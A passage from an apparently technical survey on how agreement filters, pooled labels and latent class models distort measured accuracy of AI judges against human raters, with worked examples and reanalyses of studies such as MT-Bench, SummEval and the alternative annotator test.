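In practice, errors in these estimates often make raters look better than they are. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, explains that the hidden class in a fitted model is whatever division of the items best accounts for the raters' agreement. If that differs from the truth, the raters will, under fairly general conditions, appear to make fewer errors than they do. Spencer cites data from Pepe and Janes on 666 people who took three hearing tests as well as a definitive one:

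| Hearing test | False positives, model | False positives, actual | Missed cases, model | Missed cases, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 40% | 16% | 34% |
| 2 | 13% | 36% | 24% | 38% |
| 3 | 31% | 54% | 10% | 25% |

In another of Spencer's examples, 954 university graduates answered three survey questions about whether they had ever received a poor grade. For one question, the model estimated that 1.2% of those who had received one failed to report it, but university records put the figure at 25%. Graduates who hid a poor grade in one answer presumably hid it in the others too, and the model counts such consistency as accuracy. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in the 70/30 example. Applied to all the items, the formula for pairs of raters gives an accuracy of 90.2% for the raters and 88.0% for the proxy, when the true figures are 87.4% and 84.5%.

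Standard diagnostic checks are a poor guide to where the shared errors are. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests under 504 combinations of settings, with the first two tests sharing errors among sick patients. When they fitted a model that assumed independent errors, its estimates of those two tests' sensitivity were typically 9 points too high, and in some cases 40. A common check, which compares the observed correlation between each pair of tests with the fitted one, flagged the correct pair 12% of the time and the other two tests, whose errors were independent, 65% of the time. The model had usually accounted for the strong agreement between the first two tests by overestimating their accuracy, so the misfit appeared elsewhere.

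Modelling the dependence helps if the model has the right form. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, compared Qu and colleagues' model, which uses a single hidden number per item, with one that gives every pair of tests its own correlation. The independence model did badly in most simulations with shared errors. Qu and colleagues' model did acceptably on data simulated from it, but failed when correlations differed widely between pairs, and sometimes did worse than the independence model. The model with separate correlations did best overall. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, also found large improvements from adding terms for the pairs that shared errors, provided that the researchers knew which pairs those were.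 When they did not know and had to include every pair, the calculations often failed to converge if the dependence was complex.

### Adding AI judges as raters

Since more raters make it easier to distinguish between models, a developer might add several AI judges to the panel. But AI judges share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, on 1,133 pairs of answers with trusted labels. The errors of two judges had an average correlation ρ of 0.206. The number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information is

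n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5

This figure describes how precisely the ten judges measure an average. Hossain and colleagues point out that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote or mean that 3.5 judges could replace the ten. A correlation of this size can also arise without any special similarity between the models. The human raters in the 70/30 example have an error correlation of 0.20 purely because some items are harder than others.

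The errors of stronger models were more correlated. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they provided as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also adjusted the correlations among six leading models for each pair's difficulty, as measured by the small models, and the average barely changed. A difficulty term estimated from weaker raters would therefore miss most of the correlation between strong raters' errors.

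This is a problem for any latent-class model that includes both the proxy and other AI judges. If the AI raters share mistakes that people do not make, a latent-class model that assumes independence can estimate that the AI raters are accurate and the people careless, much as it did with the first two tests in the 2024 simulations. The proxy's estimated accuracy would then rise because other AI judges make the same errors.

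### Bounds that do not assume independence

One reply to Albert and Dodd is to estimate a range instead of a single number. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) do this for the share of items that truly belong to a category, such as toxic texts, and allow AI models' errors to depend on one another in any way. Without further assumptions, any share from 0% to 100% is consistent with the models' answers. Assuming that toxic texts get at least as many "toxic" answers as harmless ones does not narrow this range, because the answers could still be unrelated to the truth.

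Useful limits on a category's share of items require outside evidence about accuracy, such as a sample of items with verified answers. If at least a share ρ of the items with a certain pattern of rater answers truly belong to the category, the category's share of all items is at least ρ times the share with that pattern. Applying the same reasoning to items outside the category gives an upper limit.

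The rule also works for a proxy's accuracy, if the category is "items on which the proxy is right". In the 70/30 example, suppose that checking a few hundred items supports these minimum figures:

| Human votes | Share of items | Supported by checking |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, match the proxy | 66.2% | proxy right on at least 97% |
| Unanimous, contradict the proxy | 7.3% | proxy wrong on at least 80% |
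| Split, majority matches the proxy | 16.5% | proxy right on at least 75% |
| Split, majority contradicts the proxy | 10.1% | proxy wrong on at least 45% |

The proxy is then right on at least 0.97 × 66.2% + 0.75 × 16.5% = 77% of all items, and wrong on at least 0.80 × 7.3% + 0.45 × 10.1% = 10%. Its accuracy is therefore between 77% and 90%, which rules out the 95.4% in the table of rival explanations. The unanimous items alone would give limits of 64% and 94%, so most of the improvement comes from checking items that a filter would have discarded.

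Chen and colleagues also show that it matters who gave each answer. When they applied their method to toxicity labels from three AI models, keeping each model's answers separate instead of counting the votes roughly halved the width of the range.

### A recipe for estimating inflation

These results suggest the following procedure for a developer who wants to know how much an agreement filter has changed a proxy's measured accuracy:

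1. Collect at least three human votes on every item, and record who cast each one. The raters should not see one another's answers or the proxy's. Set aside indeterminate items and report how many there were, because they have no true class and a latent-class model will assign them one anyway.
2. Fit a model with equal difficulty, and compare its prediction for the split items with the proxy's actual agreement on them. A large gap means that the model is wrong and that its accuracy figures are unsafe.
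3. Fit a model with varying difficulty that lets the proxy respond to difficulty differently from the human raters. For each item, the model gives a probability that the proxy's answer is correct. The average of these probabilities over the retained items, minus their average over all items, is an estimate of the inflation.
4. Draw random samples of retained and discarded items, and have experts establish the correct answers without seeing the votes or the proxy's answer. The inflation is the discarded share multiplied by the gap in the proxy's accuracy between the two samples.
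5. Fit the model again with the verified answers included.

Step 4 matters most because it needs no assumption about how errors depend on one another. In the 70/30 example, the proxy is right on 90.5% of retained items and 68.0% of discarded ones, so the inflation is 0.266 × 22.5 = 6.0 points. With 100 verified items in each sample, the standard error is about 1.5 points. That is precise enough to reject the explanation in which the proxy is always right on guesswork items and the inflation is −1.0 points, but not the one in which the inflation is 7.2 points.

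Verified answers also make the models more trustworthy. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, a follow-up paper by Albert and Dodd found that when researchers know the truth for even a small percentage of cases, the assumed form of dependence has little effect on the estimated error rates. The verified items should include contested ones, where the rival explanations differ most.

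The estimate from step 5 still needs sensitivity checks. The developer should refit the model with several forms of dependence, including errors that the proxy shares with particular raters, and report the range of results alongside the preferred estimate. Leaving out one rater at a time shows whether the estimate relies on a single person or on a pair who make the same mistakes.

Experts can be wrong, most likely on the contested items. If they were right on only 90% of the discarded items in the example, with errors unrelated to the proxy's, the proxy's accuracy there would appear to be 64.4% instead of 68.0%, and the estimated inflation would rise from 6.0 to 6.9 points. Errors that the experts share with the proxy would lower the estimate. A second expert who independently labels part of the sample can show how large the problem might be, though two experts with the same training may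 make the same mistakes.

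## How AI judges score on agreed and contested items

Some studies report an AI judge's scores separately for items people agreed on and items they didn't. These scores show how much filtering out contested items changes the overall score, without requiring a statistical model of the raters. Nearly all of these studies measure agreement with a human label rather than accuracy, so a lower score on contested items may partly reflect worse labels.

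### MT-Bench with and without ties

The practice of leaving out ties goes back at least to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for people in comparing chatbots. Six chatbots answered the 80 questions in MT-Bench, each with a follow-up. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better or whether they tied. GPT-4 judged each pair once with the answers in each order, and the researchers counted its verdict as a tie if it changed with the order.

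On the opening questions, GPT-4 and the human voter agreed in 85% of the comparisons where both named a winner. With ties included, they agreed in 66%. The first figure covers 859 of the 1,343 comparisons, a retained share of 64%. The published percentages are enough to work out roughly what happened in all of them:

| GPT-4 and the human voter | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named the same winner | 730 | 54% |
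| Named opposite winners | 129 | 10% |
| Both called a tie | 156 | 12% |
| Only one called a tie | 328 | 24% |

In the 484 comparisons where at least one verdict was a tie, the two verdicts matched only 32% of the time. These comparisons are 36% of the total, and their agreement rate is 53 points lower than that of the rest, so leaving them out raises measured agreement by 0.36 × 53 = 19 points.

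Some of that increase comes from easier guessing. A judge that picks at random among "A", "B" and "tie" will match a third of verdicts, but with only two options it will match half. The formula for Cohen's kappa can correct for this, with these chance rates in place of the usual ones:

with ties: (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.49

without ties: (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

A judge whose agreement, corrected for guessing, stayed at 0.49 would match about 75% of two-way verdicts. About 9 of the 19 points therefore come from easier guessing, and the other 10 remain after the correction. The correction is approximate because it assumes all verdicts are equally common.

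Neither 66% nor 85% is the single correct figure. The 66% figure counts a tie against a slight preference as the same error as picking opposite winners, though the judge and the person picked opposite winners in only a tenth of comparisons. The 85% figure excludes every comparison in which only one of them picked a winner.

The rule for leaving out ties also depends on the judge's own verdicts. Some of GPT-4's ties were comparisons in which it chose a different answer when the order of the answers changed. Such a reversal is closer to a failed measurement than to a finding that the two answers are equally good, so dropping it removes one of the judge's failures from its score. In a test on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time.

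An inconsistent judge gains the most from this rule. Zheng and colleagues also tested three judges on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots:

| Judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 48% |

GPT-4's lead over the other two judges shrinks from 10 or 11 points to 3 or 4 when ties are left out. It still shrinks by roughly half after correction for chance. Zheng and colleagues note that GPT-4 gave many more clear verdicts than the others, a difference that the scores without ties don't show. They also trained a small open model, Vicuna-13B, on Arena votes. It reached 57% with ties and 85.5% without, which they took as a sign that it could become a cheap replacement for GPT-4, though the 85.5% figure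 supports that much more strongly than the 57% figure does.

Even among comparisons with two clear verdicts, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two chatbots were close in quality, and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. A developer using a judge to choose between two similar versions of a chatbot should therefore expect agreement nearer 70% than 85%.

People may also call ties more readily than AI judges do. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) asked both to compare answers with planted flaws, such as false facts or bad grammar. Crowdworkers and experts chose "tie" more often than GPT-4 or an early Claude model did. GPT-4 agreed with people at close to chance level, with a kappa of 0.11 for the crowdworkers and 0.09 for the experts. But the crowdworkers and experts agreed with each other no better (0.08), so the judge was not the only cause of the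 low agreement.

### Scores at each level of agreement

Ties complicate the MT-Bench figures because they change the number of possible answers. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, avoided this problem by using MNLI and SNLI, two collections of about 10,000 sentence pairs each, where the choice is always between entailment, contradiction and neutral. Five people had labelled each pair. The researchers had Claude 3 Sonnet label each pair 20 times and compared its most common answer with the human majority.

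| People behind the majority label | MNLI: share of items | MNLI: judge matches | SNLI: share of items | SNLI: judge matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 58% | 89% | 55% | 80% |
| Four of five | 25% | 78% | 28% | 76% |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 61% | 15% | 61% |
| All items | 100% | 82% | 100% | 76% |

Keeping only unanimous items would raise measured agreement by 7 points on MNLI and 4 on SNLI. A second part of MNLI, with texts from other sources, gave almost the same result as the first, with 83% agreement overall and 90% on unanimous items. Also keeping items with four matching votes would retain about 83% of each collection and still raise agreement by 4 points on MNLI and 3 on SNLI.

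Accuracy increased less on SNLI because the judge did worse on the unanimous items there, matching 80% of the labels compared with 89% on MNLI. On non-unanimous items, it matched about 71% of the majority labels in both collections. Filtering out contested items raises measured accuracy less when a judge makes many mistakes on clear ones, so low inflation doesn't show that a judge is good.

These figures do not establish that the judge's accuracy fell on contested items. The judge could have been right 89% of the time at every level of agreement if the majority label was wrong on 14% of the items with four matching votes and 36% of those with three. This calculation assumes that only two labels were possible on each contested item and that the judge's errors were unrelated to the raters'. An error rate of 36% is high but not absurd for a 3–2 vote, especially since some sentence pairs have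 more than one defensible label. More likely, the judge made more mistakes on contested items and the labels were also worse. People also agree less with one another on these items, which is one reason a judge can seem as good as a person on them.

The inflation is larger in UPHELD, the collection of chatbot conversations in which all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The raters compared a chatbot's next message with a professional writer's. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* reports how often two AI judges matched the most common human answer. One judge answered yes or no, and the other gave a score from 1 to 5.

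| Raters who gave the most common answer | Yes-or-no judge | 1-to-5 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 75.5% | 34% |
| Three or four of five | 80% | 38% |
| All five | 93% | 63% |

Keeping only unanimous items inflates the yes-or-no judge's score by an estimated 10 to 13 points. The judge scores between 75.5% and 80% on the other three-quarters of the items, depending on how they divide between the two lower levels of agreement. That is 13 to 17.5 points below its score on unanimous items, and multiplying this gap by the discarded share of 0.75 gives the inflation. The same calculation gives 19 to 22 points for the 1-to-5 judge. These estimates leave out items where answers tied for the most votes, because there was no winning answer for a judge to match.

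In UPHELD, the yes-or-no judge's accuracy gap between unanimous and other items was no larger than the judge's gap on MNLI, about 18 points. Keeping only unanimous items inflates accuracy more in UPHELD because it discards three-quarters of the items there, compared with about two-fifths on MNLI.

Some of the unanimous items were probably very easy. To check the raters, the researchers had added paraphrases of the writer's own message and messages chosen at random. People agreed with one another most on these, so filtering out contested items would leave a larger share of them in the set.

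Filtering also changed how the AI judge compared with simpler methods. On all items, the yes-or-no judge's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with people's ratings of content. This was the same as for ROUGE-L, which looks for matching sequences of words, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to match words by meaning. On unanimous items, the correlations were 0.83 for the judge, 0.68 for ROUGE-L and 0.65 for BERTScore. A developer who looked only at unanimous items would conclude that the judge was clearly better, although it did no better than the simpler methods on the full set.

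### When agreed items do not score higher

AI judges do not always score higher on items that people agree on, and sometimes the result depends on the measure. Elangovan and colleagues had Mistral Large 2 rate the coherence of the SummEval summaries from 1 to 5. All three experts had given the same rating to only 12% of the summaries. Krippendorff's alpha between the judge and the experts was lower on these unanimous summaries (0.35) than on all summaries (0.49). Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the ratings, was higher on the unanimous summaries (0.62) than on all summaries (0.56).

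Much of this is probably because the judge gave no 1s and almost no 5s. People agreed more often on extreme ratings than on middling ones, and the experts' median rating was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. The judge could rank a summary that every expert rated 5 near the top and still score it a point or two too low. That gap lowers alpha but doesn't affect a rank correlation. A filter can therefore make the same judge look worse or better on the same summaries, depending on which measure the researchers report.

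The same paper includes a small reversal on MT-Bench, in comparisons between Claude and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 matched the human majority in 8 of the 14 cases where people were unanimous and in 16 of the 21 where 60% to 80% of them agreed. With so few cases, chance could easily explain the difference. For two other pairs of chatbots, GPT-4 matched the majority more often when people were unanimous, but those samples were also small.

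A much larger apparent reversal appears in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots respond when a user disputes an answer. An AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave each of 32,340 responses four labels, one of which recorded whether the chatbot had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. To check the judge, an expert labelled 320 of the responses, and a second expert independently labelled 100 of those.

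For the label about the original claim, the judge matched the first expert on 70.9% of the 320 responses. The two experts agreed on 69 of the 100 responses they both labelled, and the judge matched them on only 31 of those 69 (44.9%). For the other three labels, the judge matched the experts on 84% to 96% of the responses they agreed on, compared with 80% to 91% of the full sample.

The 70.9% and 44.9% figures come from different samples, so the fall between them does not measure the effect of an agreement filter. Even if the judge had matched the first expert on all 31 responses the experts disagreed on, it would have matched only 62 of the 100. To reach 70.9% overall, it must have matched at least 75% of the other 220. So unless one of the published figures is wrong, the 100 responses were harder for the judge than the rest. Within those 100, its agreement with the first expert could have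 been from 31% to 62%, so the filter could have lowered the score by as much as 17 points or raised it by as much as 14.

The judge had difficulty classifying how far a claim had changed. When the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", it matched the experts' shared label 85.2% of the time. The finer distinctions can be hard to make. For example, one chatbot said that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and, when challenged, replied that the wall had not exactly fallen but had been opened on 9 November of that year. The study counts this as a modified claim, but another reader could reasonably say that the chatbot had maintained it. Two experts can agree on how to classify such cases while a judge consistently classifies them differently.

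This affects the study's main results. The judge classified 65% of the responses as maintaining the original claim and 18% as modifying it, but many of these responses may be in the wrong group. Alnasser and colleagues advise more caution about these finer categories than about whether a chatbot kept or dropped its claim. Reporting only the average over the four labels, which was 82% on the full sample, would have hidden the problem.

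### Separating hard items from bad labels

*CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from a range of communities, offers some evidence that people and AI judges have trouble with the same items. Human annotators and two AI judges scored AI models' answers to the riddles. The annotators disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27% of the cases where the two judges disagreed, but in only about 3% of those where the judges agreed. This link is much stronger than the one Cong and colleagues found in ratings of summaries, perhaps because riddles usually have a definite solution. The comparison doesn't separate answers that are hard to mark from answers that are only partly right.

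Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found a way to separate difficulty from bad labels in grammar tests. Their main scores are for language models taking the test, not for AI judges, but the method applies to any set of items with enough human votes. Each item is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is meant to be acceptable. A model passes if it assigns that sentence a higher probability. They tested ten open models with up to 9 billion parameters on 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12.

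When one person rejects a pair's label by choosing the sentence meant to be unacceptable, the label may be wrong or the person may have made a mistake. To find out which was more likely, Tang and Qu took the pairs that one person had rejected and kept those where most of a separate group of judges supported the intended label. Language models scored 13.7 points lower on these pairs than on other pairs with supported labels (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 18.1). If the rejections had been random slips, the scores should have been about the same. One person's disagreement therefore tended to mark pairs that were hard for the models, even when the label was probably right.

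They also tested AI models as filters in place of people. In their main version, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing the other sentence in its pair, and the filter flagged any pair in which the intended sentence did not get the higher rating. Among pairs whose labels most people supported, the flagged pairs were 18.9 points harder for the language models than the rest (interval 15.8 to 22.1). The difference was 19.5 points when the researchers checked the labels with the separate judges they had used in the comparison with one person.

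In one of the French pairs, two sentences about a painter's work differ only in whether they call oil, acrylic and watercolour *matériaux* or *médiums*. 92% of the native speakers chose the intended word, *matériaux*. All seven AI filters in the study flagged the pair, and only two of the ten language models preferred the intended sentence. Removing the pair would delete a valid question that most of the models get wrong.

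Removing every pair that the Gemini filter flagged raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random left it unchanged. In French, the filter removed 426 pairs, a quarter of the total, but only 85 of them had labels that lacked majority support. It left in 27 of the 112 pairs with such labels.

The size of the flagged group gives a rough estimate of how much of the 5.6 points came from difficulty. About 19% of the pairs with supported labels were flagged, and these were 19.5 points harder, so removing them would add nearly 4 points. The remaining gain, a little under 2 points, would come mostly from removing bad labels. By the same calculation, a filter based on one person's vote would flag 11% of the pairs with supported labels and add about 1.6 points just by removing harder pairs.

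Tang and Qu suggest that AI filters and language models prefer the same sentences because they learned from similar text, though they did not test this. If they are right, selecting items by agreement among AI models, as the study of grammar correction did for its training data, would favour items that suit other AI models, so it would be a poor way to choose items for validating an AI judge.

A repeat of the study on Dutch sentences gave weaker results in the same direction. The pairs that the Gemini filter flagged were 13.4 points harder, and removing them raised scores by 1.6 points more than random removal did. Pairs that one person had rejected were 8.5 points harder. The difference between AI and human flags was clear for only one of the seven AI filters, and the researchers added this comparison after seeing their first results. The claim that AI filters are worse than a single person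 is therefore less secure than the claim that both remove hard items. On the English and French tests, filtering mainly harmed the scores themselves and hardly changed the ranking of the ten models, with at most 2 of the 45 possible pairs changing places.

One part of the study asked three AI models to choose the better sentence in each English pair. The models agreed with the human majority 94% to 95% of the time, but they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels people did not support, while a single person caught 47%. There were only 19 such pairs, so the exact rates are uncertain. Because bad labels were so rare, a judge could agree with people on nearly every pair and still miss most of the bad labels the check was meant to find.

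## Comparing an AI judge with a human rater

Removing contested items usually raises a judge's score, but it also tends to make the judge look worse than a human rater. If only unanimous items are kept, the human raters agree with one another 100% of the time, so a judge can at best equal them. Contested items bias the comparison in the judge's favor. When two raters split on a yes-or-no item, their agreement with each other is 0%, but any answer from the judge matches one of them, so even a coin toss would average 50% agreement with the raters and appear to beat them.

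The 70/30 example, in which 30% of items are hard for both people and the proxy, shows how large these biases can be. Each rater is right on 87.4% of items and the proxy on 84.5%, so the proxy is slightly less accurate than a person. The table shows how often a rater and the proxy each match a randomly chosen member of a three-person panel.

| | All items | Unanimous items | Items split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
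| Panel members, with one another | 82.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| A fourth rater, with the panel | 82.3% | 92.3% | 54.5% |
| The proxy, with the panel | 80.5% | 90.1% | 54.0% |

The proxy seems to be 10 points worse than the panel members on unanimous items and 21 points better on split ones. Compared with the fourth rater, it is about 2 points worse on unanimous items and half a point worse on split ones. The fourth rater is exactly as reliable as the three panel members, but only the panel's answers were used to sort the items.

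Elangovan and colleagues found the gap between judges and people widest on unanimous items, and this sorting accounts for at least part of it.

### Pooled labels favour the judge

A second mismatch arises in many validations because researchers score the judge against a label pooled from several people, then compare the result with how often two individuals agree. Suppose that every rater is right on 80% of yes-or-no items, with independent errors. Two raters then agree on 68% of items. The majority of five raters is right on 94%, so a judge as accurate as one rater matches the majority label on 76.5%. The judge seems 8.5 points better than a person because the majority label contains fewer errors than a single rater's label.

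*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared its AI judges with labels pooled from five experts and found kappas of 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 on three criteria. These fell within the ranges for pairs of experts, and the paper concludes that the judges were comparable to people. It also reports kappas of 0.66 to 0.88 between the judges and individual experts, which is the fairer comparison and here supports much the same conclusion.

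Even in a fair comparison, an AI judge that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other doesn't necessarily have better judgment. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) lists four models with kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, slightly above the human average of 0.801. It suggests that the models may be more reliable than individual people, or that they may miss nuances that cause legitimate disagreement. Agreement figures can't show which explanation is correct. If people split 60–40 on every item, two people agree 52% of the time, while a judge that always gives the more popular answer, right or wrong, agrees with a random person 60% of the time.

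### A matched human baseline

He and colleagues tried to remove both mismatches in three software-engineering benchmarks. They reanalysed the judge that each original study had found best: GPT-4-turbo for 1,163 code summaries, each rated by three people; GPT-4 for 400 messages describing code changes, each rated by six; and Mistral Large for the readability of 124 pieces of code, each rated by nine. The pooled label for each item was the median of its human scores.

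The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were shuffled among the items. The version for ordered scores treats a 1 against a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. As with kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. If two raters disagree on every yes-or-no item, D_o is 100%, D_e is about 50% (because both answers are equally common), and alpha is about −1.

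He et al. sorted the items into high, partial and low consensus. A code summary had high consensus if all three scores matched, partial if two matched and low if none did. A message had high consensus if its highest and lowest scores were equal, partial if they were one point apart and low if they were further apart. The readability groups depended on how many of the nine raters gave the median score.

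On the 200 low-consensus ratings of how well a message explained the reason for a change, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the pooled label, while the six raters had an alpha of 0.40 with one another. He and colleagues call this difference the raw gap, which is 0.24 when calculated from the unrounded alphas.

To calculate the matched human baseline, they compared each rater's scores with the median of the other five. This gave an alpha of 0.57, which cut GPT-4's lead to 0.06, a difference that chance could explain. They then split the six raters into two panels of three. One panel determined which messages had low consensus, and the other supplied the pooled label and the human baseline. GPT-4's lead averaged 0.03 across all 20 possible splits.

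In a comparison with individual raters, GPT-4 still had a small, statistically significant lead of 0.07. But the same six people had determined which messages counted as low-consensus, so although this comparison avoids the pooled label, it doesn't remove the selection effect.

### A human in the judge's role

The apparent lead was much larger on ratings of whether a code summary covered the right content. On the 23 Java summaries with low consensus, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.45 with the pooled label, compared with 0.02 for the matched human baseline. This lead of 0.43 was statistically significant, and it was the same size on 68 Python summaries. Matching the baseline did little here because holding out one of three raters leaves two, and the median of two ratings is just their midpoint.

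He and colleagues therefore scored each human rater as if that person were the judge. They held out one rater, selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and scored the held-out rater on those summaries. They repeated this for each rater and averaged the results.

| Lead over the human baseline, in alpha | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, where all three raters differed | 0.43 | 0.43 |
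| Human in the judge's role, where the other two raters differed | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries as that human | 0.26 | 0.30 |

An ordinary rater also seemed far better than the human baseline, so GPT-4-turbo's lead is not evidence of unusual skill. The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because the person and the model were compared with the same two raters on the same summaries. The person did better by 0.22 in Java and 0.09 in Python.

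Selecting items for unanimity also distorts the comparison. In another check, He and colleagues scored each held-out rater on messages that the other five had rated unanimously. Human alpha fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for how well a message captured the change and to 0.76 for how well it explained the reason, but GPT-4 was still significantly worse. In a similar check for code readability, Mistral Large's shortfall on high-consensus items fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

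### Results on all items

Over all items, the judges that the original studies had found best scored below the matched human baseline on every criterion. He and colleagues also tested three newer models:

| Alpha with the pooled label | Held-out human | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
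| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Messages: what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Messages: why it changed | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
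| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The original judges' shortfalls ranged from 0.03 to 0.30, and the readability shortfall could be due to chance. All three newer models were significantly below the human baseline on every criterion, and none beat the original judge on more than four of the nine. The newer models used the original studies' prompts unchanged, so better prompts might have helped.

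Two systems that combine several AI ratings did better than a held-out human on readability. CodeVisionary, whose agents negotiate a score, reached 0.52 and SE-Jury reached 0.46, while the human reached 0.40. CodeVisionary's lead was significant in the check that excluded the held-out rater from the label. But it scored only 0.02 on the fluency of Java summaries and 0.09 on the fluency of Python summaries.

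He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, which is 0 for random scoring and 1 for the average human rater. It is based on the distance between the judge's score and each person's score, and it gives more weight to items on which people agree. Ratings of why a change was made, on which people agree less, are half the items but receive 17% of the weight. The score therefore partly filters out disagreement. The same human ratings determine both the weights and the level that counts as 1, so a new human rater would probably score below 1.

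### The alternative annotator test

A researcher may simply want to know whether a model can replace a human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items:

1. Hold out one annotator. For each item, measure how well the model and the held-out person each agree with the remaining annotators.
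2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus a margin ε, which allows for the model's lower cost. The suggested margins are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Repeat for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

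This comparison is matched because the model and the held-out person are compared with the same remaining annotators, but it still depends on a representative set of items. In the 70/30 example, the proxy's rate is 1.8 points below the person's, so with 200 items it would usually pass at a margin of 10 points. On unanimous items alone, the difference is 9.9 points, and the proxy would almost always fail.

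On yes-or-no items that split three annotators 2–1, every model passes, even one that answers at random. If the held-out person is in the majority, the other two disagree with each other, so the person and the model each match exactly one of them and tie. If the held-out person is in the minority, that person matches neither of the others, so the model cannot do worse.

A model can also pass by giving the most common answer. In SummEval, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score of 5 for consistency with the article. Mistral-v3, a small model that also mostly answered 5, was the only one of six models to pass on that criterion without examples in its prompt. It did at least as well as a held-out expert on 87% of summaries, compared with around 45% for the others. Yet across all four criteria, its scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. A judge that almost always answers 5 is little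 use for finding inconsistent summaries. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

### AltRA-Test and very low human agreement

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to label many items, which crowdsourced datasets often lack. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement by working with panels. Their test, AltRA-Test, repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of them at random with the model's label. It then compares the alpha of the mixed panels with that of the all-human panels. With α_h as the human alpha, replacement may lower agreement by at most

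margin = 0.1 × (1 − α_h)

The model passes if the loss stays within this margin in at least about 95% of the resamples.

The margin grows as human agreement falls, to allow for subjective tasks. But an uninformative model also lowers agreement less when human agreement is already low. Suppose a model picks labels at random, in the same proportions as people, and replaces one member of a panel of three. Only one of the panel's three pairs of labels is still human, and the other two agree no better than chance. Alpha therefore falls by two-thirds of α_h, its value for the all-human panel.

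| Human alpha | Loss from a random label | Permitted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.040 |
| 0.20 | 0.133 | 0.080 |
| 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.095 |

The two losses are equal at a human alpha of 0.13. Below that, random labels are within the margin, but they pass the test only if the result is also certain enough. In simulations, a random model never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below that level.

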